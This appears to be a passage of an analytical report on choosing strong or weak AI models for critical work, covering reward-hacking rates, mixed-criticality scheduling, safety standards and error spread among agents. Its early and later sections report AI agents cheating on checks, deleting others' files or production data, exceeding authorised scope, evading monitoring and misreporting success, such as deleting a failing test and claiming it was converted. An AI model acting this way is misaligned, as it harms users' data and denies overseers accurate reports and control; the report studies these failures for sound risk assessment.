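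A higher test score does not move a model into a better class under this scheme. If Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 are both too complex to analyse, they need the same kind of protection around them, however much better Fable is at the work.

### How often agents cheat

Agents sometimes pass a check on their work without doing the work properly, which researchers call reward hacking or cheating. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing how often models do this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives each one's average rate over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks.

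*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

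The rates below come from Gray Swan's own pages and from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
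| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures give some support to the second premise. Several of the leading models cheat very little, and the worst result belongs to a model from Google's faster, cheaper Flash line. But cheating does not simply fall as capability rises. Fable is a tier above Opus and has the same rate, so a company that paid for the higher tier would see no less cheating on this test. The choice of developer would matter more, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic hold the first seven places. This suggests that training has a large effect on this kind of failure.

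An average rate can also hide a weakness in one kind of task. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. A company whose work resembled that one scenario would have a much less dependable agent than the score suggests.

Other tests have found a newer model behaving worse than its predecessors. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports simulated cybersecurity tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran before the model's release. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the results show what the model would attempt, and customers would see less of it.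 The model at the top of Gray Swan's list, GPT-6.2 Astra, is a later version, and a model may be less likely to misbehave on ordinary office-like tasks than in a hacking challenge.

How often an agent cheats also depends on the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did so when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A low cheating rate in single-agent tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will be dependable in a team.

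Cheating can distort the capability rankings too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. A strict warning reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when given a warning. A buyer who chose by pass rate could pick a model that ranked highest because it found the answers online.

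Low-stakes work can give an early warning of such behaviour. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that a model that cheats on minor tasks will do worse when the stakes are higher. InternetUA's report gives this some support, citing Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If the company used one model for everything, it could observe that model's conduct on hundreds of harmless tasks a day. When it divides the work between two models, it learns nothing from the logs and commit messages about the model that edits the payment code. The company could recover some of this evidence by giving the strong model a sample of the routine work.

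### When capability is the danger

So far we have considered models that do their tasks badly or dishonestly, but a model can also do harm by being good at something. It helps to separate three sources of harm because they favour different assignments.

Harm from incompetence occurs when a model tries to do what its user wants and gets it wrong, as when the payment agent introduces a rounding error. For this kind of harm, a more capable model is more dependable, so the strongest model is usually the best choice for critical work.

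When someone misuses a model to attack a hospital's computers, a weak model that fails does less damage than a strong one that succeeds. Anthropic applied this reasoning when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This reverses the usual assignment by giving the most hazardous requests to the less capable model.

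The two assignments can conflict within a single company. Suppose an engineer asks for help with a security hole in the payment system. The task is highly critical, so the company wants its strongest model. But a description of the hole may look much like a request for help exploiting it, and a safeguard of this kind could pass the request to a weaker model. The company should check which model answers its security questions before it relies on the answers.

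Harm from a model's own aims occurs when it pursues something that neither its user nor its developer wanted. Cheating is a mild form, since the agent pursues a passing grade at the expense of the task. More capable models can do more damage this way. In AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was normal in its tests at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A model with little hacking skill could hardly have caused the same trouble, however willing it was to ignore the limits.

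AISI has made this point more generally. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that cheating could have worse consequences as models become more capable, even if they cheat at the same rate, because stronger models may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. Stronger models are also becoming harder to oversee.

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk assessment gave limited capability as the main reason for confidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and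 Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because of what the models could not yet do, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. If the reviewers are right, the main reason to think the risk is low is that the model's abilities are limited, so each more capable model weakens the case for low risk unless there is better evidence about its aims.

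Some of those limits may already be weakening. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered models that could speed up AI research. METR again judged the risk of catastrophe low for Anthropic's models as of mid-July, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

However, a weaker model can misbehave more often, so concern about a model's own aims does not by itself justify choosing the weakest one. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's test, though it could probably do less damage with each attempt. It is better to choose a model with a good record of conduct and give it only the access it needs, which for an agent that edits payment code does not include the password to the live customer database.

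### Weighing the two kinds of failure

For ordinary business tasks, errors of competence still seem to be a much larger problem than misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, is the closest thing to a measure of serious misconduct in everyday use. It found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. The non-reasoning models in Zellinger and Thomson's study got 22% to 31% of the hardest mathematics problems wrong. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and the 2% figures exclude milder cases.

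Some misconduct also begins when an agent cannot do its task. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It could not get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and reported that it had converted the tests. A more capable agent might have converted the test and had no failure to hide.

Even the strongest models make honest mistakes. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate research task, it also chose poorly between measures of success.

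Information on how much damage agents do is less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents publicly reported by users. An automatic classifier rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about serious failures than trivial ones, so the collection does not show how often agents cause harm. It does show that the harm varies greatly in severity, which a single failure rate does not capture.

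The company can include this in its calculation. If each mistake costs $1,000, the strong model costs about $80 less per payment task than the weak one. Suppose the strong model could also cause harm that the weak one could not, for example by getting around an access control and corrupting customer records, at a cost of $20,000. The strong model would lose its advantage if this happened in more than about one task in 250. Tight permissions and working backups might reduce the cost of the incident to $2,000, and it would then have to happen in more than about one task in 25 to cancel the advantage.

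The company should therefore still use the strong model for the payment code, because the weak one would make five times as many mistakes and offer no more assurance. But it should choose the model's permissions and the backups according to the damage the model could do, and shouldn't relax them because the model scores well.

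## How mixed-criticality scheduling shares scarce resources

Once the software company has chosen the strong model for its payment code, it has to make sure the model is available when payment work arrives. Its account may allow only a limited number of calls a day, and less critical work may use them up first. Engineers have the same problem with processor time. Since 2007 they have developed a mathematical theory of how critical and less critical programs can share a processor.

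### Vestal's model

Control programs usually repeat the same work. A drone's flight controller, for example, might read the sensors and adjust the motors every ten milliseconds. Engineers call such a program a task and each run of it a job. A task has a period, the shortest time between the starts of two consecutive jobs, and a deadline by which each job has to finish. Engineers also need the task's worst-case execution time, the longest that a job could occupy the processor.

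For most programs nobody knows this time exactly. Engineers can take the longest run from ordinary tests, design harsher tests, or trace the paths through the code and count processor cycles. The more certain they need to be that no job will exceed the figure, the larger it tends to be. Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, based a scheduling model on this conjecture. Each task has a criticality level from A, the highest, to D, and several bounds on the execution time of the same code, one for each level of assurance.

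Engineers then check each task using the bounds for its level. In Vestal's smallest example, a level B task runs every 2 milliseconds and takes 1 millisecond by the level B bound, but 2 by the more cautious level A bound. A level A task runs every 4 milliseconds and takes 1 millisecond by either bound. The usual rule gives priority to the task with the shorter deadline, here the level B task. By the level A bounds, that task could then occupy the processor all the time, and the level A task would fail its check. If the level A task goes first, it finishes after 1 millisecond. The level B task needs only level B assurance, so it is checked with the level B bounds and finishes after 2 milliseconds, exactly at its deadline.

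Vestal, who worked at the avionics maker Honeywell, tried the method on three workloads from production aircraft systems. The time engineers had set aside for each task exceeded its longest run in testing by an average of 21%, 72% and 34% in the three workloads. Vestal's analysis made some of that unused time available to less critical tasks. Every task could then run 11%, 42% and 59% longer than conventional analysis allowed before any missed its deadline. The two larger gains also required cutting long critical tasks into short slices, so that they could have high priority without long delays to urgent but less critical tasks. Vestal called the results suggestive, because Honeywell had not collected the data for this purpose.

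### Why critical tasks do not always go first

Always running the most critical task first would be simpler, but it can waste a great deal of capacity. Burns and Davis give an example that works for a critical job of any length. Suppose a minor job needs 1 second and is due in 2, while a critical job needs 100 seconds and is due in 101. Both finish on time if the minor job goes first, but if the critical job goes first, the processor would have to be about 50 times faster to meet both deadlines.

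Designers therefore often give an urgent minor task priority over a critical one. Researchers call it criticality inversion when the critical task has to wait for the minor one. A short wait does no harm if the engineers have allowed for it. But a fault in the minor program could keep it running indefinitely, so something has to stop it when its time is up. *MCS safety* (Heiser, 2026) describes preventing such interference as a core duty of the operating system.

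Mixed-criticality scheduling is harder on chips that run neural networks, because many of them cannot interrupt a job once it has started. In *MESC*, Guan, Wei and colleagues (2025) modified an open-source chip design to switch jobs between any two instructions. The modified design resolved criticality inversions, in which a less critical job delays a more critical one, 300 times faster than one that could not interrupt jobs, with less than 5% overhead.

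### Normal and high-criticality modes

Vestal's original model had no way to adjust scheduling while the system was running. *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Davis, 2011) added this ability in a scheme called adaptive mixed-criticality scheduling. It has two levels of criticality, low and high. A low task has a single time budget, while a high task has a normal budget and a larger, more conservative one.

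1. The system starts in normal mode, in which the processor always runs the waiting job with the highest priority.
2. A timer records how long each job has run. If a job uses up its normal budget without finishing, the system switches to high-criticality mode.
3. In high-criticality mode, low tasks stop and high tasks may use their cautious budgets.
4. The system returns to normal mode under a rule that the designers choose, for example when no high task has work to do.

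The scheme is meant to satisfy both the system's designer, who is confident that every job will keep to its normal budget, and the certifying authority, which will accept only the cautious figures for critical tasks. Every task meets its deadline if the designer is right, and the critical tasks still do if the authority's caution proves justified.

To check this, engineers calculate each task's response time R, the longest that a job can take from arrival to completion. Let C be a task's budget and T its period. While a job is waiting or running, a task j with higher priority can interrupt it at most ⌈R / T_j⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up. In normal mode:

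R_normal = C_normal + Σ ⌈R_normal / T_j⌉ × C_j,normal

The sum covers every task with higher priority. Because R appears on both sides, engineers start with R equal to the task's own budget and recalculate until the value of R stops changing.

A high task must also meet its deadline if the mode changes while it is running:

R_change = C_cautious + Σ_high ⌈R_change / T_k⌉ × C_k,cautious + Σ_low ⌈R_normal / T_j⌉ × C_j,normal

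The last sum counts low tasks only up to R_normal. If the high task has not finished by then, some job must have exceeded its normal budget, so the system has already switched modes and the low tasks have stopped. A third check omits the last sum and covers a system that has settled into high-criticality mode. Engineers need all three checks because a system can meet its deadlines in both modes and still miss a deadline during the switch.

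Baruah and colleagues compared the scheme with three simpler ones on thousands of randomly generated sets of 20 tasks. Always giving high-criticality tasks priority could schedule the fewest sets, and Vestal's original method could schedule more. Stopping low-criticality tasks that exceeded their budgets made many more sets schedulable, and dropping all low-criticality tasks at a mode change made the most schedulable.

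### A worked schedule

Suppose a drone has one processor for its camera software and its flight controller. Each task's deadline is the end of its period.

| Task | Criticality | Priority | Period | Normal budget | Cautious budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Low | Higher | 5 ms | 2 ms | None |
| Flight control | High | Lower | 10 ms | 3 ms | 7 ms |

In normal mode, the two tasks use 2/5 + 3/10, or 70%, of the processor. If the designer permanently reserved the cautious budget for flight control, the two tasks would need 110%, so the drone would need a faster processor.

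The equations give flight control three possible response times:

- In normal mode, R starts at 3 and becomes 3 + ⌈3/5⌉ × 2 = 5. Recalculating gives 5 again, so flight control finishes by 5 ms.
- If the system drops camera work at the mode change, R = 7 + ⌈5/5⌉ × 2 = 9. Flight control meets its deadline with 1 ms to spare.
- If camera work continues, R = 7 + ⌈R/5⌉ × 2, which rises from 7 to 11 and then to 13. Flight control misses its deadline by 3 ms.

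The table below follows one flight control job that needs its full cautious budget.

| Time | Camera work dropped | Camera work continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 ms | Camera | Camera |
| 2–5 ms | Flight control uses up its normal budget | Flight control uses up its normal budget |
| 5–7 ms | Flight control | Camera |
| 7–9 ms | Flight control, finishing at 9 | Flight control |
| 9–10 ms | Idle | Flight control |
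| 10–12 ms | Next flight control job | Camera |
| 12–13 ms | Next flight control job | Flight control, finishing at 13 |

With these numbers, the designer could also solve the problem by giving flight control the higher priority. Flight control would then finish within 7 ms whatever the camera did, and in normal mode the camera would finish at exactly 5 ms. The mode change becomes necessary only if the camera's deadline is tighter, say 4 ms. The simpler arrangement is worth trying first because its safety does not depend on stopping the camera in time.

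### Objections from the safety standards

Esper and colleagues object mainly to flight control's dependence on the scheduler. Flight control finishes at 9 ms only because the scheduler stops the camera, and would finish at 13 ms if the scheduler did not. Under the standards, designers should keep critical and less critical functions from affecting each other. The section *How a weaker model's failure reaches critical work* describes these rules. Esper and colleagues think a designer would find it very difficult to show a safety authority that the two functions were separate enough under all conditions. They recommend suspending only tasks that have no safety role.

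IEC 61508 allows graceful degradation, which means dropping a system's lesser functions after a failure to keep its main ones running. In the standard's example, a computer stops logging errors so that it can keep controlling the equipment. But as Esper and colleagues point out, the standard ranks these functions by priority, not by integrity level. A low integrity level doesn't justify switching a function off, because an ASIL A failure can be as deadly as an ASIL D one.

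Esper and colleagues also object to giving each task several execution-time estimates. The standards require more rigorous testing at higher levels, but none requires a larger time estimate at each level. More rigorous work might produce a smaller estimate by ruling out cases that a rough method had to allow for. They consider the estimate less important than what the system does when a program exceeds it.

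In a 2014 paper in Cucu-Grosjean and Davis's *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Mixed Criticality Systems*, Burns, of the University of York, answered the complaint about dropped tasks. Designers expect the system to stay in normal mode, so an overrun counts as a fault. The mode change is a planned response to that fault, like the "limp home" mode that a car enters when an engine sensor fails. On this view, the theory guarantees that high-criticality tasks will survive a timing fault, rather than recommending that low-criticality ones be abandoned.

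Vestal did not expect engineers to find every execution-time bound for every task, and some later versions of the model use only two bounds per task. Burns and Davis acknowledge that it would be hard to say how much confidence a 10% larger budget adds.

Burns and Davis, of the York group, also concede that "functionality that has low criticality cannot simply be dropped". One reason is that ISO 26262 lets engineers build a highly critical function from different components with lower criticality levels, and removing one would undermine the safety case for the whole function. *Incorporating Robustness and Resilience into Mixed-Criticality Scheduling Theory* (Baruah and Burns, 2019) adds that the original theory covered only checks made before a system runs. Many of the resulting algorithms therefore cope poorly when something goes wrong in operation.

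These replies answer the charge that the theory is careless about low-criticality tasks, but they don't address isolation. Baruah and colleagues require developers to verify the timer and the software around it to the level of the most critical task they serve. This makes them less likely to fail to stop the camera, but flight control still depends on their stopping it. Esper and colleagues' advice seems right for safety systems, and it would also suit the software company, which has plenty of work that doesn't involve charging customers.

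### Degrading gradually

Much of the later research is about milder responses than dropping every low-criticality task at the first overrun. In *Robust Mixed-Criticality Systems*, Burns, Davis and Baruah (2018) distinguish two ways to withstand a limited number of faults. A "fail operational" system keeps working in full, while a "fail robust" system may skip an occasional job as long as it meets every other deadline. If the faults exceed that limit, the system has to reduce its service. Burns and Davis list seven ways to do so, all of which have rough counterparts in the company's work.

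| What a scheduler can do with low tasks | What the company could do with ordinary AI tasks |
|---|---|
| Let jobs finish if they have started | Let agents finish their current task on the strong model |
| Lower their priority | Handle them only when no payment task is waiting |
| Run them less often | Summarize logs hourly instead of every ten minutes |
| Let them miss an occasional deadline | Skip one summary in five |
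| Give them less processing time | Use the weak model or a lower reasoning setting |
| Move them to another processor | Use another supplier's model |
| Drop them in a planned order | Stop writing commit messages first, then summaries |

Some researchers give each task an importance rating, separate from its criticality, to decide the order in which to drop tasks. For example, the company's product recommendations need little assurance, but they earn enough that the company should keep them running long after it has dropped commit messages.

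The system also needs a way back to normal mode. The simplest method is to wait until the processor is idle, which can take a long time on a busy system. Burns and Davis describe an alternative called the bailout protocol. It tracks how much processor time critical tasks use beyond their normal budgets, then subtracts the time other tasks save by finishing early or not running. The system can return to normal mode soon after the total reaches zero. In simulations, this was much quicker than waiting for the processor to be idle.

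### Sharing a quota of strong-model calls

Tasks also share a quota of calls to the strong model, and ordinary work can use it up, as the Codex user who asked for separate model settings complained.

Suppose the company's plan allows 200 strong-model calls a day, and each task takes one call. The company usually has 50 payment tasks a day, but it may have 120 on the day before a major release. Its engineers also send the strong model ten of their harder ordinary tasks an hour, or 100 over a ten-hour day. The company therefore needs 150 calls on a usual day. With 120 payment tasks it would need 220, so 20 tasks could not use the strong model.

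If nothing separates critical tasks from routine ones, the last tasks to arrive go without the strong model, however critical they are. A routine refactoring might use the strong model in the morning, while a payment fix late in the afternoon goes to the weak model because a programmer once made that model the fallback. With the failure rates and prices used earlier, moving 20 payment tasks to the weak model would raise their expected cost by about $1,590, which is about four times what the company saves in a day by sorting its tasks.

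A silent fallback of this kind is an unplanned mode change. The system has moved to a lower level of service, but nobody chose which tasks should get it, and the engineers who review the payment fix may not know that a weaker model wrote it.

The company could instead plan the change by having the software send ordinary tasks to the weak model once the payment work makes its 51st call of the day. As with the drone, the company has to check what happens during the change. A processor provides new time every millisecond, but a used call is not available again until the quota resets, so the ordinary calls already made plus up to 120 for payments must not exceed 200. The plan therefore works only if the 51st payment call comes within the first eight hours, before ordinary work has used more than 80 calls. If it comes at the end of the day, payments could be 20 calls short.

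Limiting ordinary work to 80 calls a day would be easier. This always leaves 120 for payments, and the engineers would lose only 20 strong-model calls on a usual day. The company could also buy a larger quota, which is much easier than adding a processor to a drone in flight. Esper and colleagues note that designers of safety systems commonly keep a 50% margin on resources such as processor time. An organisation that can afford such a margin for its AI models may not need a mode change.

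Something outside the agents must enforce any such limit. An instruction to use the strong model sparingly will not stop an agent stuck in a loop, which could use up a day's calls in minutes. IEC 61508 recommends a "time fence", which ends a program when it exceeds its time budget. The company could put a program between its agents and the models to count calls and refuse any over the limit. It should test that program as carefully as the payment code, since a fault in it could leave the payment agent without a model.

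The company also has to decide what happens to a payment task when no strong-model calls are left. In flight control, being late is itself a failure, but a change to payment code can usually wait until the next day, which is much safer than giving it to the weak model. In an emergency, an engineer could do the work. If the company allows the weak model to do payment work as a fallback, the software should record which model wrote each change so reviewers know which ones need a closer look.

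### Errors that a timer cannot detect

In Vestal's scheduling model, every task runs on the same processor, and critical tasks have more time reserved for them. Scheduling theory is about capacity, so it doesn't justify giving critical tasks a better AI model. The reason to use the stronger AI model on payment code is still its lower failure rate.

The trigger for the mode change does not transfer well to AI agents either. A timer can detect that flight control has run for 3 ms without finishing, and software can similarly count an agent's tokens, calls or minutes and catch one that keeps repeating a failed step. But an agent that introduces a rounding error may finish early, well within its budget, and report success. The response-time equations guarantee that critical tasks will meet their deadlines if the budgets are right, but no similar equation bounds how many wrong answers a model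 gives.

The company could use other warning signs, such as a failed test or a low confidence score, to decide when to call the strong model. Some of the same researchers have studied this approach for chains of classifiers, which *What routers and cascades sort by, and how well* discusses. These signs are less reliable than a timer because a wrong answer can pass the tests and receive a high confidence score.

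A tight budget can hide a failure. An agent near its limit may submit untested code and report that the work is done, whereas a control program that runs out of time is plainly unfinished. The company should therefore base the limit for payment tasks on the hardest past cases, not the average. If a task still reaches the limit, the software should stop the agent and pass the task to an engineer.

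## How a weaker model's failure reaches critical work

A reserved quota keeps the strong model available for payment work, but the payment agent can still act on bad information from the cheap model. The practice's third premise is that a weaker model's failure stays within its own task. Safety engineers assume that such a failure can spread, and they expect developers to show otherwise.

### The highest-level rule

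IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general safety standard, requires developers to treat a program that combines functions of different safety integrity levels (SILs) as belonging entirely to the highest level, unless they can show that the functions are sufficiently independent. Suppose a SIL 3 emergency stop and a SIL 1 status display share a processor. Unless the developers can show that a fault in the display won't affect the stop, they must build the display to SIL 3 as well. The rule also applies to software with no safety role. Similarly, under DO-178C, aircraft software components that developers cannot show to be separate count as one component, at the level of the worst failure any of them could cause.

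Developers have to show that components are independent. Part of this is what car makers call freedom from interference, which means that no failure passes from one component to another and breaks a safety requirement. The components must also not fail together from one shared cause, a problem that *Using several weaker models for one critical task* discusses.

IEC 61508-3 calls for components to be separated in both space and time. Separation in space means that one component cannot change the data another uses. Engineers usually rely on memory-protection hardware, which stops a program from writing outside its own area of memory. Separation in time means that one component cannot make another fail by taking too much processor time or by holding on to a resource both need. Fixed time slots and time fences provide this separation.

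Separate components still have to exchange data. Under the standard's guidance, a component should accept data from a lower level only if it can verify that the data are good enough for its own purpose, and one-way messages are preferable to shared memory. A braking controller that gets the outside temperature from the entertainment system, for example, could check that the reading is recent, plausible and close to that of its own sensor. If any check fails, the controller can assume ice.

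Engineers call this kind of enforced separation partitioning. The partitioning mechanism, typically a small operating-system kernel and the hardware settings it controls, must itself meet the highest level among the components it separates, because a fault there could remove the protection for all of them at once. This is expensive, but it lets developers build each of the other components only to the level that component needs.

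Under the rule, the software company would have to give every log summary, search result and note that the payment agent reads the same status as the payment code, unless it could show separation. Using a strong model for all of them would not be enough, because the summaries would also need the tests and reviews that payment code gets.

### Ariane 501

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, in June 1996, about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The inquiry board traced the loss to a function that had no purpose after liftoff.

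Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance units, one active and one in reserve, to measure its position and motion. Before launch, an alignment function calibrated each unit. On the older Ariane 4, engineers had let this function run past the planned lift-off time so that they could quickly resume a countdown interrupted in its last seconds. Ariane 5 did not need this, but it reused the software, so the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

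Ariane 5 also gained horizontal speed five times as fast as its predecessor. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment function tried to convert a number related to that speed into a 16-bit format, but the number was too large to fit. The developers had protected four of seven variables against this kind of error but not this one, partly to limit the load on the processor. The specification required a unit to shut down after such an error. The reserve unit shut down first, and the active one followed within a tenth of a second for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned sideways and broke up.

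The alignment function would have seemed harmless after lift-off if analysed by itself, since nothing used its results. It caused damage because it shared a processor and an error-handling rule with guidance, and the main computer then failed to check the data it received. The board recommended switching alignment off immediately after lift-off and, more generally, running only the software that the flight needs.

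The company could easily adopt the second recommendation, because an agent that tidies comments in the payment repository doesn't need to run during a release, even if its job looks harmless.

### Channels between agents

Programs on a shared processor interfere with each other mainly through memory and time, but agents have more channels for interference. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and defences, grouped by the boundary where separation first breaks down: between agent and user, tool, execution, other agents or the outside environment. Most of the routes below cross more than one of these boundaries.

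| Channel | A weak agent's mistake | Possible effect on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Omits failed refunds from the log summary | The payment agent fixes the wrong fault |
| Retrieved facts | Finds an outdated page of the card processor's manual | New code relies on a feature that has changed |
| Shared memory | Records that amounts are in dollars when they are in cents | Every agent that reads the note uses the wrong unit |
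| Code | Writes a helper function that rounds down | The payment system imports the function |
| Tools | Breaks a test script so that it always passes | The payment agent takes faulty code for sound |
| Credentials | Runs a clean-up command with a key to live data | Customer records disappear without any strong agent being involved |

Shared memory needs particular care because an error there outlasts the task that produced it. The note about dollars could go unread for a month and then mislead an agent that has no record of who wrote it or why.

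A weak agent that has credentials can bypass the strong one. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported incident in which a coding agent ran into mismatched credentials in a test environment and ended up deleting production data and backups with a single command.

Text also differs from most data in a control system, such as temperature readings, because it can carry instructions. An agent that reads a summary ending "the refund module has already passed review" may skip its own checks, even if the model that wrote the summary was only guessing. Jing and colleagues argue that an agent should treat another agent's message as a limited contribution, and that failure begins when it trusts the message by default.

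### Five weak inputs to one strong model

Suppose the payment agent reads five things before it changes any code: a log summary, a search of the code base, notes on the card processor's manual, a list of similar past bugs and a report on the latest tests. The weak model produces all five, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The strong model notices most of the errors, or they turn out not to matter, but a fifth of them get through and spoil the result. Each input then has a 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% chance of doing harm, the same as the strong model's own failure rate. If these events are independent, the chance that the work is right is

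0.98 × (1 − 0.02)⁵ = 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886

The failure rate on the payment task rises from 2% to about 11.4%. That is worse than the 10% the weak model would have on the same task if all its inputs were correct. Over 50 payment tasks a day, the company would have 5.7 failures instead of one. At $1,000 each, the additional failures would cost about $4,700 a day, compared with the $390 a day the company saves by sorting its tasks.

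The strong model is still worth using, because the weak model would fail on 18.6% of payment tasks given the same inputs and the same ability to notice errors in them. But the company would be wrong to use the 2% failure rate from tests with clean inputs in its calculation.

The failure rate depends heavily on how many errors the strong model misses. If it missed only one in 20, the rate would be 4.4%. Running the five inputs on the strong model would have a similar effect, bringing the rate to 3.9% for an extra $2.45 a task. The share of errors missed is also the hardest number to measure, because unnoticed errors leave no record. Experiments on teams of agents give some idea of its size.

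### What the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 measure

The best-known figures on error propagation come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that errors grow 17.2-fold when agents work independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinates them. These figures cannot be multiples of the failure rate, because single agents in the study failed on 53% of tasks, and 17 times that would exceed 100%.

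The 2026 revision of the study covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent design, several agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralized design, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralized design, agents debate one another. The hybrid design has a central orchestrator but also allows some direct communication between agents.

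| Design | Amplification factor | Tasks solved | Extra turns compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | None |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 58% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 263% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 515% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 285% |

Kim and colleagues define two kinds of amplification. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and they put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The table gives trace-level factors, which estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record. The highest value, for independent agents, is hard to interpret even under that definition, because these agents exchange no messages and the study's count of error types shows no coordination failures for them.

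The trace-level factor also does not predict performance in the current version. In a regression that accounts for other features of the teams, neither its direct effect (p = 0.66) nor its interaction with the number of tools is distinguishable from zero. One interaction passes the usual significance threshold (p = 0.02) and suggests that amplification matters more on tasks a single agent already does well, but it is not significant after the study corrects for testing 19 effects at once. The decentralized design has the second-highest factor and solved the most tasks.

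The study's better evidence on the company's question comes from 13 further configurations on a web research benchmark, in which Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models within a team. Compared with the same design using strong models throughout, centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average, while decentralized mixed teams scored two points higher, largely because of their stronger members. The losses also depended on which role the weaker model had (see *Which steps in a chain of models need the strongest one*). The models date from 2025 or earlier, and 13 configurations on one benchmark cannot settle much, but the centralized result is consistent with weak models' errors reaching the final answer.

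### Following a planted error

Three other studies deliberately introduce an error into a team and track where it goes. None of them compares strong models with weak ones, so they don't show how often a weak model would make the error.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building agent teams, each with three or four agents. They gave the first agent, or the coordinator, an outdated notice about a move to a new data source and measured the share of agents that came to rely on it. In five frameworks, every agent relied on it, even where one was a reviewer. In the sixth, the figure was 89%.

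In two frameworks where a coordinator directs several workers, a false notice given to the coordinator reached every agent, while one given to a worker reached 16% of agents in one framework and 10% in the other. A cheap model is therefore a poor choice for compiling the briefing that all the company's other agents read, even if compiling it is easy.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the error in round t. Then

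sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round, and β is the chance that a reader adopts the error after one message from an agent relying on it. The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. In a test with five agents that all read each other, β was 0.37. An agent would then have a 37% chance of adopting the error after hearing it from one colleague, 60% after two and 75% after three. The test used a meaningless code word, which agents may repeat more readily than a claim they could question.

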